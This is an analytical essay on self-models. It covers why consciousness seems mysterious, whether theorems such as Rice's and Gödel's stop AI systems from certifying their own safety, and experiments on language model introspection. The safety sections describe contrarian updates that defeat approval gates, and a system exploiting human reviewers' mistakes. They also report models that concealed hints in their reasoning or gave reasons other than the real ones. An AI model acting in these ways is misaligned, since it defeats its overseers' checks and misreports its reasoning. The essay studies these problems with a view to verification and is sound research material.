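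McDermott's examples from vision support the view that the omission is optional. To judge depth, the brain matches small pieces of the left eye's image with pieces of the right eye's and compares how far they have shifted. We are aware of the depth but not of the matches or the shifts. He argues that we could have been aware of all of these, or only of a final conclusion, such as that we are looking at two flat pictures through a stereoscope. Training can also change what we notice. Artists learn to see how small a distant person appears, which most people overlook because they see the person's actual size.

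McDermott argues that a self-model must leave something out, using the example of a robot standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot predicts what will happen and uses the prediction to decide whether to roll away. To represent everything that causes its decision, it would need a complete model of itself, which McDermott calls incoherent. If it tried to simulate itself on a faster processor, the simulated robot would also look for a faster processor. If it read its own program, it would come to the instruction to read its own program. He concludes that the robot must treat its own choice as exempt from causal laws, and that having free will means making decisions with such a model.

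The point about reading the program is mistaken, since Kleene's theorem shows that a program can obtain and use its own full text without an endless loop. McDermott is right that the robot can't always simulate its decision before making it, but the robot could still correctly represent the decision as the result of an unfinished calculation. McDermott says that by "must" he means only what rational design requires, so the exemption is a sensible design choice and not a logical necessity.

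He has a better argument that *something* in the system has to go unexplained. A robot in a burning building can say that it took one corridor because there was less fire there. If we ask why it doesn't want to be destroyed, it can give no further reason. Its designers caused it to have that goal, but that isn't its reason for having it. Similarly, someone who can tell a high note from a low one can say only that they sound different. Any finite series of reasons has to stop somewhere, but designers can choose where it stops. They could also tell the robot exactly what caused the goal or judgment where it stops.

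### Which theorem would make the omission necessary?

To show that the omission is unavoidable, we would need a theorem showing that a self-model cannot represent how experiences arise. The counting argument and Breuer's theorem show that part of a system cannot record the present state of the whole, but a general explanation of pain doesn't require the position of every molecule. The puzzle also arises about other people. A surgeon looking at a patient's brain may find it just as hard to see how it produces the patient's pain, although she isn't trying to record her own state. She may understand the patient's pain by imagining her own, and so carry over a gap in her self-model, but the theorems don't explain why her self-model would lack the *general* facts about how brains produce pain.

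*I, G(Zombie)*, a draft essay on an internet forum, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any sufficiently expressive mind must have a gap. But Gödel's theorems limit what a consistent system can prove about itself, not what it can describe, and human beliefs probably aren't consistent. Being unable to prove something also doesn't explain why people assert with complete confidence that they are conscious.

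Diagonal arguments about prediction support Minsky's account of the will more than they explain why consciousness seems mysterious. A system that can't always predict its own choices has a reason to treat them as open, but the way red looks is puzzling even when nobody is trying to predict anything.

The philosopher Bernard Molyneux has a regress argument aimed directly at the mystery, which the online *Symposium on Bernard Molyneux, “The Logic of Mind-Body Identification”* discusses. If two things are identical, they have all the same properties. Suppose we claim that a certain pain is a certain brain state. The pain is unpleasant, but the brain state doesn't seem to be. We could then:

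- accept that the brain state is unpleasant too, which looks like dualism;
- deny that the pain is unpleasant; or
- identify unpleasantness with some physical property of the brain state, such as causing activity in a particular region.

If we choose the last option, unpleasantness and the physical property will also seem different, so we have to reconcile them, and so on. Molyneux argues that, given some plausible commitments, the other two options aren't available for minds and brains. We can therefore either continue forever or trust that someone could complete the series. If we trust this, we are left wondering how the identity could possibly be true.

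Chalmers replied in the comments that an infinite series of identities is not a problem if a finite set of principles settles all of them. Molyneux doubted that such principles exist, because each identity depends on further facts. For example, if molluscs can have unpleasant experiences without desires, then unpleasantness can't be the tendency to cause a desire. Chalmers answered that finding the right identities for basic mental properties is hard, but once we have them, the identities at higher levels should follow.

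Molyneux assumes that experiences seem to have positive properties that physical things don't seem to have. If he is right about the regress, his argument may explain why the puzzle is hard to get rid of once it arises, but a theory of self-models also has to explain why experiences seem to have these properties.

### Why missing information isn't enough

In 1968, the philosopher David Armstrong compared the mystery of consciousness to a stage illusion in which a sheet hides a woman's head. The audience members don't see a head, so they think they see that she has none. Armstrong thought that we make the same mistake when we don't notice that consciousness is a brain process and so have the impression that it isn't one.

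Chalmers objects that we don't usually make this mistake. When one person's head blocks our view of another's, the second person doesn't look headless. Someone may have no idea how their computer works without thinking it works by non-physical means. Missing information explains why people don't know what an experience is made of, but not why it positively seems non-physical.

A better reply is that the self-model replaces what it omits with something simple. Chalmers illustrates this with colour. A visual system can record each colour as a position on red-green, blue-yellow and brightness scales. This is enough to tell which objects match and which colours are similar. But these scales aren't connected to the ones the system uses for physical properties such as size and position, so colours seem to be qualities that can't be reduced to physical ones. The philosopher Derk Pereboom and others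 suggest that introspection labels mental states in a similar way. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) describes a related 2019 proposal, in which agents infer that they have mysterious inner qualities because assuming them helps to predict their own and other people's responses.

This reply makes the necessary version harder to defend. A theorem might show that a self-model must leave something out, but it wouldn't show what the system puts there instead. A robot could store the label "complex process, details unavailable" and report no mystery.

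The reply also doesn't explain why people resist it so strongly. Most people can accept that objects don't really have the colours they appear to have, but find it much harder to accept that their experiences don't have the qualities they appear to have. If the colours and the qualities are both simplified labels, this difference needs an explanation.

### Self-models that don't produce a sense of mystery

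An incomplete self-model isn't enough to cause puzzlement, since a car's fuel gauge gives very incomplete information about the car and nobody expects the car to be puzzled. Minsky could answer that puzzlement also requires a model of the self-model, so that the system can ask what kind of thing it is. That excludes fuel gauges, but not people's knowledge of their own beliefs. We know what we believe without being aware of the brain processes involved, yet the belief that Paris is the capital of France doesn't seem nearly as mysterious as a toothache. For this reason, Chalmers calls it "clearly false" that self-models inevitably produce a sense of mystery.

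One response is that the self-model represents beliefs by what they are about, such as Paris, and so doesn't need simple qualities to label them. Chalmers thinks a more promising response is that we seem to be directly acquainted with experiences, as if they were present to us and showed us their whole nature, but not with beliefs. But we would then have to explain, without appealing to consciousness, why we seem to be acquainted with experiences.

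The comparison counts more heavily against the version in which the omission is necessary. Breuer's theorem and Gödel's theorems don't distinguish between pains and beliefs, so they can't explain why only pains seem mysterious. If the omission is a design choice, the self-model may represent pains and beliefs differently.

### Explaining the reports and explaining experience

Illusionists hold that consciousness, at least as we usually think of it, is an illusion that introspection produces. They argue that if we can explain why people believe they have non-physical experiences without assuming that they do, we have no reason to trust the belief. Chalmers takes this argument seriously but doesn't accept its conclusion. A computational explanation of behaviour doesn't mention neurons, although neurons carry out the computation. Likewise, an explanation of why people report being conscious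 might not mention consciousness, even if consciousness helps to cause those reports.

Chalmers still thinks that the mechanism responsible for consciousness should play a central part in producing what people say about it. This is a problem for theories such as integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how a physical system integrates information. The theory implies that a simulation of a person could integrate no information and still make all the same reports, so its defenders need to explain what integrated information contributes to those reports. Irvine, who doesn't believe there is a genuine hard problem, similarly argues that anyone who regards consciousness as fully real has to say how solutions to the meta-problem bear on the hard problem.

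White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that the meta-problem will settle the debate about consciousness, because each of the main positions can explain the reports in its own way and we can't tell which explanation is correct. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* is more optimistic, claiming that orthodox physicalism already explains the intuitions. Evidence that self-models cause the reports would make illusionism more plausible, but it wouldn't show that there is no experience to explain.

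### Evidence that could separate the two versions

If the omission is optional, the sense of mystery should vary with what a self-model contains, but if it is unavoidable, every sufficiently capable system that models itself should have that sense. Surveys of people don't yet provide much evidence either way. In one survey of professional philosophers, 56% accepted physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it, but someone can accept physicalism and still feel that consciousness couldn't be physical. Chalmers found hardly any experiments on how common the central intuitions are, and suggested studying them across cultures and in children.

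Showing that neuroscientists remain puzzled also wouldn't help much. Minsky predicted that even a complete scientific theory would leave our everyday self-models divided, because the division is useful in practice. Reading about the visual system doesn't give anyone introspective access to it.

Software experiments could be more informative. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris built a simple program that proves theorems about itself and produces reports resembling some things people say about consciousness. Researchers could build two such programs that differ only in whether the self-model includes the process that produces their colour judgments. If only the program whose self-model omits this process reported something inexplicable, that would support the claim that the omission matters and can be avoided. If both did, the cause would have to be something they share, such as the way they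 label colours, but showing that every possible design has the same result would require a proof.

The programs would have to produce these reports without copying them from people. Language models learn from human writing about consciousness, so their statements that it is mysterious are poor evidence for either version. Tests of whether they can detect their own internal states don't settle whether they have experiences either, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges about its own results. Chalmers adds that Muehlhauser and Shlegeris's program is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious, which is a reason not to treat such reports as a test for consciousness.

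Consciousness might also seem mysterious for reasons that have little to do with self-models. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* attributes the mystery to an inflated expectation that other people, or we ourselves, could understand us perfectly. If that is right, changing what people expect from communication should affect their sense of mystery more than giving them better access to their own mechanisms would.

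## What the theorems prove about AI systems that check themselves

A self-model could let an AI system inspect itself and report whether it is safe. Several papers and essays from 2026 argue that no general AI system can do this reliably, and some add that a second AI system can't reliably check the first either. One relies on Rice's theorem, published in 1953, and the others rely mostly on related diagonal arguments.

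### Rice's theorem

If some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program P, whether the function P computes has that property. We derived this earlier from the recursion theorem, but the halting problem gives a more direct proof.

Suppose a command `safe` could always tell whether a program will ever print "launch". To find out whether a program M stops on input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w without printing anything and then prints "launch". The new program prints "launch" if and only if M stops on w, so `safe` would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For a different property, we change only the last step. After running M, the new program behaves like some program that differs in that property from one that never answers.

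The theorem is about what programs compute. It doesn't cover properties of their text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which a program can easily check. The theorem also applies beyond self-checking, since the programs `safe` examines could be written by anyone.

A checker can avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "unknown". Suppose it approves a program only if every print instruction in its text can print only numbers. It never approves a program that prints "launch", but it also fails to approve many harmless ones. If the checker prints 1 for "approved" and 0 for "unknown", it can read its own text and correctly approve itself.

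### An argument that AI systems can't certify their future safety

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. An update rule turns each program into its next version. The argument makes three assumptions about this rule:

- What the new version computes depends only on what the old version computed.
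- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and the update leaves it unsafe.
- The update makes at least one safe program unsafe.

Whether the update leaves a program's safety status unchanged then depends only on the function the program computes. The update doesn't change the status of the program that never answers, but it makes a safe program unsafe, so by Rice's theorem no program can determine for every program whether its status will change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent certificate of safety.

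This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 7, and suppose each update adds 1 to every answer. This rule meets all three assumptions, so no general method can tell, for every program, whether the update will change its status. But a program that always answers 8 will answer 9 after one update, then 10, then 11. Its behaviour changes with every update, yet it is easy to prove that it will always be safe.

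Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using a second AI system as a supervisor can't solve the problem. If the supervisor is weaker than the system it checks, it can observe only part of that system's behaviour and may miss a violation. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this is itself a general, self-modifying AI system that needs a supervisor, and so on without end.

The first half of this argument holds for a supervisor that only tests outputs on a finite set of inputs. But a supervisor that reads the program's text can establish from the instruction "double the input" that the output is even for every whole number. The second half depends on the assumption that the supervisor modifies itself. A supervisor that can run any program need not change its own, and engineers can keep its program fixed.

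Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem, though it limits self-improvement somewhat, and that no general theorem can determine whether a particular system is unsafe.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But a system can be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another. If a program searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about numbers and prints the first one it finds, we can be sure it won't print "launch", even if we don't know whether it will ever print anything.

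### Checking one system instead of every system

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate, a program that must accept or reject each update an AI system proposes. It proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on the update's own text, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

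Adding randomness doesn't help. If a gate tossed coins and had at most a one-in-three chance of error on each update, a program could check every possible sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict, which would always be right. Hiding the gate's code makes a contrarian update harder to write, but such an update still exists.

These results show only that a gate can't guarantee both that it never approves a bad update and that it never blocks a good one. It can meet the first guarantee by rejecting every update, or the second by accepting every update. A more useful gate accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. If the proof rules are sound, this gate never approves a bad update, but Moser and colleagues show that it blocks infinitely many good ones, which is the better kind of error for safety.

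Designers can also build systems that are easier to prove safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no method can check every possible AI system. They propose starting with components already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. They also describe a filter for any system that always stops, in which a second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with one it is known to approve. Nobody then has to analyse the original system, but the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty.

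Real machines are finite, so in principle we can check them exhaustively. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always stops, so if its input has L bits, we could test all 2ᴸ inputs. For an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, that means roughly 10³⁰¹ tests, far too many to run. A proof based on the network's structure may be much shorter.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that safety must hold on every finite hardware configuration, and cites a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem implies that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. But this is again a limit on a general method. We can prove many particular statements about all finite structures, and someone who wants to run one system on one computer may not need a proof that covers them all.

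A time limit also makes checking possible. If the gate tests a fixed number of proposed updates for T steps each, it always finishes. A contrarian update can't defeat it, because the update would have to run the gate itself, which takes more than T steps. However, the gate guarantees only how an update behaves in its first T steps.

Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong without contrarian behaviour. Suppose a system can solve all ten tasks in a benchmark, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes it solve one more task quickly and lose the ability to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five of the tasks. The gate approves every update. Testing the system occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

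### Whether an AI system can derive its own limits

Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, argues that every finite system of rules needs outside help to derive at least one statement about its own limits. Buono goes further about AI, holding that if an AI system states that it generalises poorly, the statement must have come from people and not from the system's own reasoning.

Gödel's first theorem guarantees that any consistent system with enough arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove. The claim about *all* finite systems also assumes that a system reasoning about its own limits would have to contain an endless series of representations of itself. The quine shows that this regress doesn't apply to programs.

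Buono also relies on the premise that rules "act on terms, not on themselves". One example is a system with two rules for addition:

0 + x → x

s(x) + y → s(x + y)

Here s(x) means the number after x. If a and b are new symbols, neither rule applies to a + b, so the system can't simplify it. Buono argues that the system can't detect this, because it would have to list its own rules and compare the expression with each one.

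These two rules can't do that, but a larger set of rules can include coded copies of all its rules and process them as data. A program that reconstructs its own text can carry out the whole comparison. Formal systems with enough arithmetic can also prove statements about their own limits, such as that they can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent.

Buono makes a related error in claiming that a program can decide which statements a system derives because it can list all the derivations. The program will eventually find a derivation for any statement that has one, but if a statement has none, the program may search forever.

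An appendix applies the theorem to language models, treating each as a huge table that gives the next token (a word or part of a word) for every possible text. Buono concedes that practical models probably can't express enough about their own derivations for the theorem to apply, but argues that a model combined with a proof checker can. Gödel's theorem limits the checker's proof rules with or without a language model, however.

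### Spivack's claim that every self-model has a blind spot

*Representational Incompleteness*, by the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack, presents a theorem about a table whose rows and columns stand for a system's possible states. The theorem shows that the table lacks the row we get by altering every entry on its diagonal. This is the negative form of Lawvere's theorem. Spivack calls the result strictly more general than Lawvere's, but it is set in types and functions, which Lawvere's theorem already covers.

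The theorem is correct, and Spivack reports that Lean, a program for checking proofs, has verified it. The check guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement doesn't match what its author meant, the check "can still certify the wrong theorem", according to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Spivack's formal statement is about tables and functions, and its application to minds and AI systems is a separate claim that Lean hasn't checked.

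In another essay, *Scaling Doesn't Fix the Self-Model Problem*, Spivack describes the missing row as information about the system that its self-model can never capture. He concludes that a larger model would have the same blind spot and that a model's step-by-step reasoning about itself must be incomplete. He is right that every larger table also lacks some row. But his conclusion requires the missing row to describe the system, which is true of contrarian systems but not of systems in general. If a system doesn't behave as the missing row says, the row describes it falsely, and leaving it out does no harm.

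In *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, Spivack uses a different theorem: no sufficiently expressive system can have an internal procedure that correctly determines a nontrivial property of behaviour for every input. This is close to Rice's theorem, and it depends mainly on the requirement that the procedure be right about *every* input. Spivack infers that a system's report that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its designers intended, is not evidence that it is. But a procedure that is sometimes wrong, such as a smoke alarm, can still provide evidence.

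He also infers that tools for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, can't be complete if they rely on a model's explanation of itself. But he exempts facts about how a model is built, such as whether it uses a particular weight, and much interpretability research is about such facts.

Spivack holds that outside evaluators can escape these limits, but in *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge* he extends the limit to AI systems that judge other systems of the same type. The second claim is closer to what Rice's theorem implies, because an outside AI system is also a program and can't have a method that works for every program either.

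### When a system vouches for itself

We can't rely on a system's statement "I am safe" alone, because an unsafe system could print the same words. But a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so an AI system can write a proof about its own program and submit it to a small, independent proof checker.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* points out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a proof checker can be written in 300 lines of Python. It reports that AI systems' success rate at proving that existing code met its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the systems had to write both the code and the proof, they succeeded 27% of the time in the language Lean and 44% in Rust. People still have to make sure that the specification captures what they mean by "safe".

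Gödel's second theorem implies that a system cannot prove its own rules consistent if they are consistent and include enough arithmetic. An outside checker with stronger proof rules may be able to prove them consistent, but we then need some reason to trust the stronger rules.

An outside checker has a clearer advantage when the system could use the verdict to decide what to do. A system that can run its own checker can then act in a way that makes the verdict false. An outside checker can avoid this by withholding its verdict until the system has acted, or by running for longer than the system can.

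An outside checker can also help when a fault might affect both the system and its self-model. For example, the quine with an added comment still printed its old text, but anyone who compared the printout with the program would notice the difference. A second copy of the quine would print the same outdated text. Spivack similarly notes that adding evaluators who all miss the same problems doesn't improve coverage. He concludes that improvement requires diverse *external* evaluators, but two different internal tests can also catch different problems.

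An outside checker needs at least as much information about a system as the system itself has. Someone who can only test a program on a few inputs has less information about it than a system that has its own text and a valid proof covering every input.

The outside checker could also be a person. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because such a gate isn't a program that always reaches a verdict by itself. But human reviewers can make mistakes, and a system that learns which updates they tend to approve may be able to exploit those mistakes.

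## How well language models predict and report on themselves

Experiments can measure how much a particular AI system knows about itself, which the theorems don't determine. Most of these experiments use language models, because we can ask them questions. A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the list, and the last one gives a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the layers again. The numbers inside the layers, called activations, are the model's internal state while it runs.

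A model can make true statements about itself without examining itself. For example, it may describe itself as a language model only because it learned to do so in training. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which a model has if it can correctly report something about itself that an equally informed outsider can't.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They didn't ask for the answer itself, because a model could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer the question. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then asked each model the question separately to check its prediction.

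At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. On sets of questions not in the training data, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

One study tested for privileged access by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first's, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too, even though this training included no examples of self-prediction. But the models struggled to predict the third word of an answer, or anything about long answers such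 as stories.

Two models may also differ in what they have learned, which could give one an advantage at predicting itself without any special access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by comparing models that had learned nearly the same things. They tested 21 openly available models on grammar and word prediction. A model's probabilities for two sentences show which one it treats as more acceptable, and researchers can also ask it directly. The models' direct answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

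These results are compatible, because Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did poorly before fine-tuning.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, even without fine-tuning, models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But unlike the other models in Binder's study, these had not been trained on the behaviour they were predicting, so they were not equally informed outsiders.

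In one test, Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 repeatedly choose between two actions in ethical dilemmas after written reasoning. Without written reasoning, the model's predictions of these choices were much closer to them than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. They conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. However, asking for a prediction might simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found some evidence of this in another model, Qwen3-32B, which drew on more of the text when predicting its choice.

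### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its answer by silently computing the answer and then reading off the property, which they call self-simulation. A person asked which letter their answer to "name an animal" would begin with might do the same, by thinking of an otter and replying "O". The person has an advantage over others in predicting this answer, because others might have thought of a different animal. But the person hasn't observed how their memory came up with the otter.

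A model that simulates itself can use its own workings, so it doesn't need a description of them. Self-simulation would explain why GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less well than Llama did, since GPT-4o had to imitate a different system. It would also explain why the predictions kept up with changes in behaviour, because training that changes a model's answers also changes its simulation of them. Binder and colleagues didn't test whether the models simulate themselves internally. Both they and Naphade and colleagues forbade written reasoning, but that doesn't rule out self-simulation.

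To observe its own processing, a model would need information about *how* it reached an answer, such as which part of the prompt (the text it received) led to it. A model could simulate itself perfectly and still lack this information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was the first option. The models tended to choose the first option too, but usually gave other reasons for their choice. In another experiment, models used hints in the prompt but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. In experiments from the 1970s, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the real causes.

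The number of layers also limits self-simulation. A model normally uses all its layers to produce one token, so to report a property of that token it has to compute the token early enough to leave layers for the report. A 500-word story takes hundreds of runs through the layers, but the model has to predict a property of the story in only a few.

### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can check whether a model's report about its internal state is true only if they know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic therefore altered the state himself. For example, he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a list of numbers representing the concept of dust. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts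 into it, added these numbers to its activations and asked whether it detected anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own strange output.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same concepts didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions. The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could dominate its answer. With "vegetables" injected, for example, it replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes it denied noticing anything but still mentioned the concept. With "ocean" injected, it reported no injected thought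 and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." These rates may not apply to current models, since Lindsey tested none newer than Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. Among coherent answers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but correctly named at most 13.9% of the concepts at any layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave any false alarms, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

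The wrong guesses suggest why naming was harder. About 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partly recognised the concepts, we would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, they sometimes name the right concept because the injection makes them more likely to produce that word.

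The injections also made Qwen more willing to agree with false statements. At one setting, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting. At many other layers, it agreed that another model had received an injection as often as it reported one in itself.

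Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect injections. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injected concept contained anything unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated them through the text, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They couldn't test Claude, because people outside Anthropic don't have access to its activations.

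If introspection only requires a report that depends causally on the state it describes, a model that detects unusual activations may have a little of it. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its internal state *as* its internal state. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some measurement passed a threshold. Its reports could be accurate, but it wouldn't have introspection in this stronger sense.

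### When the text gives the answer away

Some apparent introspection doesn't require access to internal states. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and showed the model examples from each group. The model could then sort new sentences, and the researchers took this as evidence that it was monitoring its activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task using only the word embeddings that enter the model's first layer. The classifier did as well as the model or better.

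They found the same problem in a test of whether models know how strongly they hold conflicting beliefs. For example, a model may believe that the capital of France is Paris while the prompt says it is Rome. The models chose among three levels of strength and were right 42–54% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 50–57% of the time. Clues in the text don't explain Lindsey's results, because the text in his experiment didn't indicate which concept he had injected.

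Another example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the computer picks tokens. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), found that models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same text could guess the temperature equally well. The computer applies the temperature after the last layer, so the model can learn about it only from the text.

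*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the clues from the text to test whether models can *control* their internal states. A model repeated the same sentence 50 times and received a score after each repetition. The score depended on the model's activations, for example on whether a classifier labelled them positive or negative, but the model wasn't told this. It could raise its score only by changing its activations while producing the same words.

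Across four models, the activations became more positive over the session, but this also happened when Aoki and colleagues rewarded negative activations or gave random scores. Some effects of the feedback were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. This was a hard test, since the classifiers were only 73.1% accurate on average and 50 scores may be too few to learn from. A model might also be able to report a state it can't control.

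### Whether the report depends on the state

A report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026). They trained models to report the activation of a single artificial neuron, and the reports were accurate on new text. But when they replaced the activation with a random value, the reports often didn't change to match, much as a quine still prints its old code after someone adds a comment to it. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other information.

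Tang and colleagues largely solved this by including replaced values in training. The models' reports of natural activations also improved, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. However, a model that could report on some neurons couldn't report on others without further training.

The order of the layers causes part of the difficulty. During each run, a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so fewer layers can respond to a neuron near the end than to one near the start. Without the special training, reports on neurons in the second layer sometimes followed the replaced values closely, with a correlation of up to 0.86. For neurons in late layers, the correlation was at chance level unless the neuron was processing the last token.

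Where training stores information also matters. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 invented characters. One character might choose between washing machines by giving certain weights to noise, price and three other features. The models were trained only on examples of choices and were never shown the weights.

Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices already followed the intended weights fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82. But when the model was asked what the weights were, its answers barely matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report the weights. In models with accurate reports, the choices and the reports also relied on more similar parts of the network. A smaller model that normally gave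 poor reports gave much better ones when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. This suggests that a model can report what it has learned only if the information is available early enough for the layers that produce the report.

### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of producing each token, immediately or later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to find those that didn't depend on a particular context. The results let them translate a model's activations into a short list of words.

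When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted, but the words active in its internal states included "halfway" and "done". Only a few such words were strongly active at a time, and most of what the model represented did not take this form. When the researchers suppressed these word representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

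So a model seems able to put only a small part of its internal state into words, although the method may underestimate that part because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. A model can also be ready to say a word without knowing anything about itself. For example, a model with "dust" active may start talking about dust without recognising that it is in that state.

Models could learn to report some things about themselves that they currently can't. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that models don't observe their internal states during ordinary training, so they have little opportunity to learn to describe them. He trained models to answer questions about these states, such as which of a layer's specialised subnetworks had responded most strongly to a given word. With 256 subnetworks, a random guess would be right 1 time in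 256. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities.

### What causes the failures

The experiments suggest different causes for different failures:

| Failure | Likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prediction of short answers | Training | Fine-tuning improves it |
| Reports that don't follow a changed activation | Training, and architecture for late layers | Training on changed values largely fixes it, but few layers can read a late one |
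| Poor prediction of long answers | Cost | Simulating a long answer takes many runs through the layers |
| Wrong reports of temperature | Architecture | The layers never receive the setting |
| Noticing an injection without naming it | Unknown | The models may detect only that something is unusual |
| Little control over activations | Unknown | The test may have been too hard |

Diagonal and regress arguments don't predict any of the failures in the table, so it lists no theorem. The diagonal argument about prediction needs a contrarian system, but in Binder's experiments the model gave its answer in a separate conversation and never saw its prediction, so it couldn't act against it. If we told a model to predict its next answer and then give a different one, and it followed the instruction, its predictions would always fail, however well it knew itself.

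A milder form of this dependence did occur. Training a model to predict itself also changes its behaviour slightly, which could make the predictions out of date. Binder and colleagues therefore compared the predictions with the behaviour of the newly trained model. Despite this change, the models predicted themselves better than before the training.

The regress argument doesn't explain these failures, because it concerns a model that contains a part-for-part copy of itself, and the experiments required much less, such as one character or the value of one neuron. The counting argument doesn't explain them either. A short answer can't list the roughly two million numbers that Llama 3.1 405B passes between its layers for each token, but it can identify one of 821 concepts, since that takes only ten bits and a single word can carry more.

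Of language models' failures to predict themselves, their difficulty with long answers is the closest to what a theorem would imply. But the time hierarchy theorem only rules out a fast method that works for every program. A model that almost always writes happy endings, for example, could predict that its next story will end happily without simulating the story.
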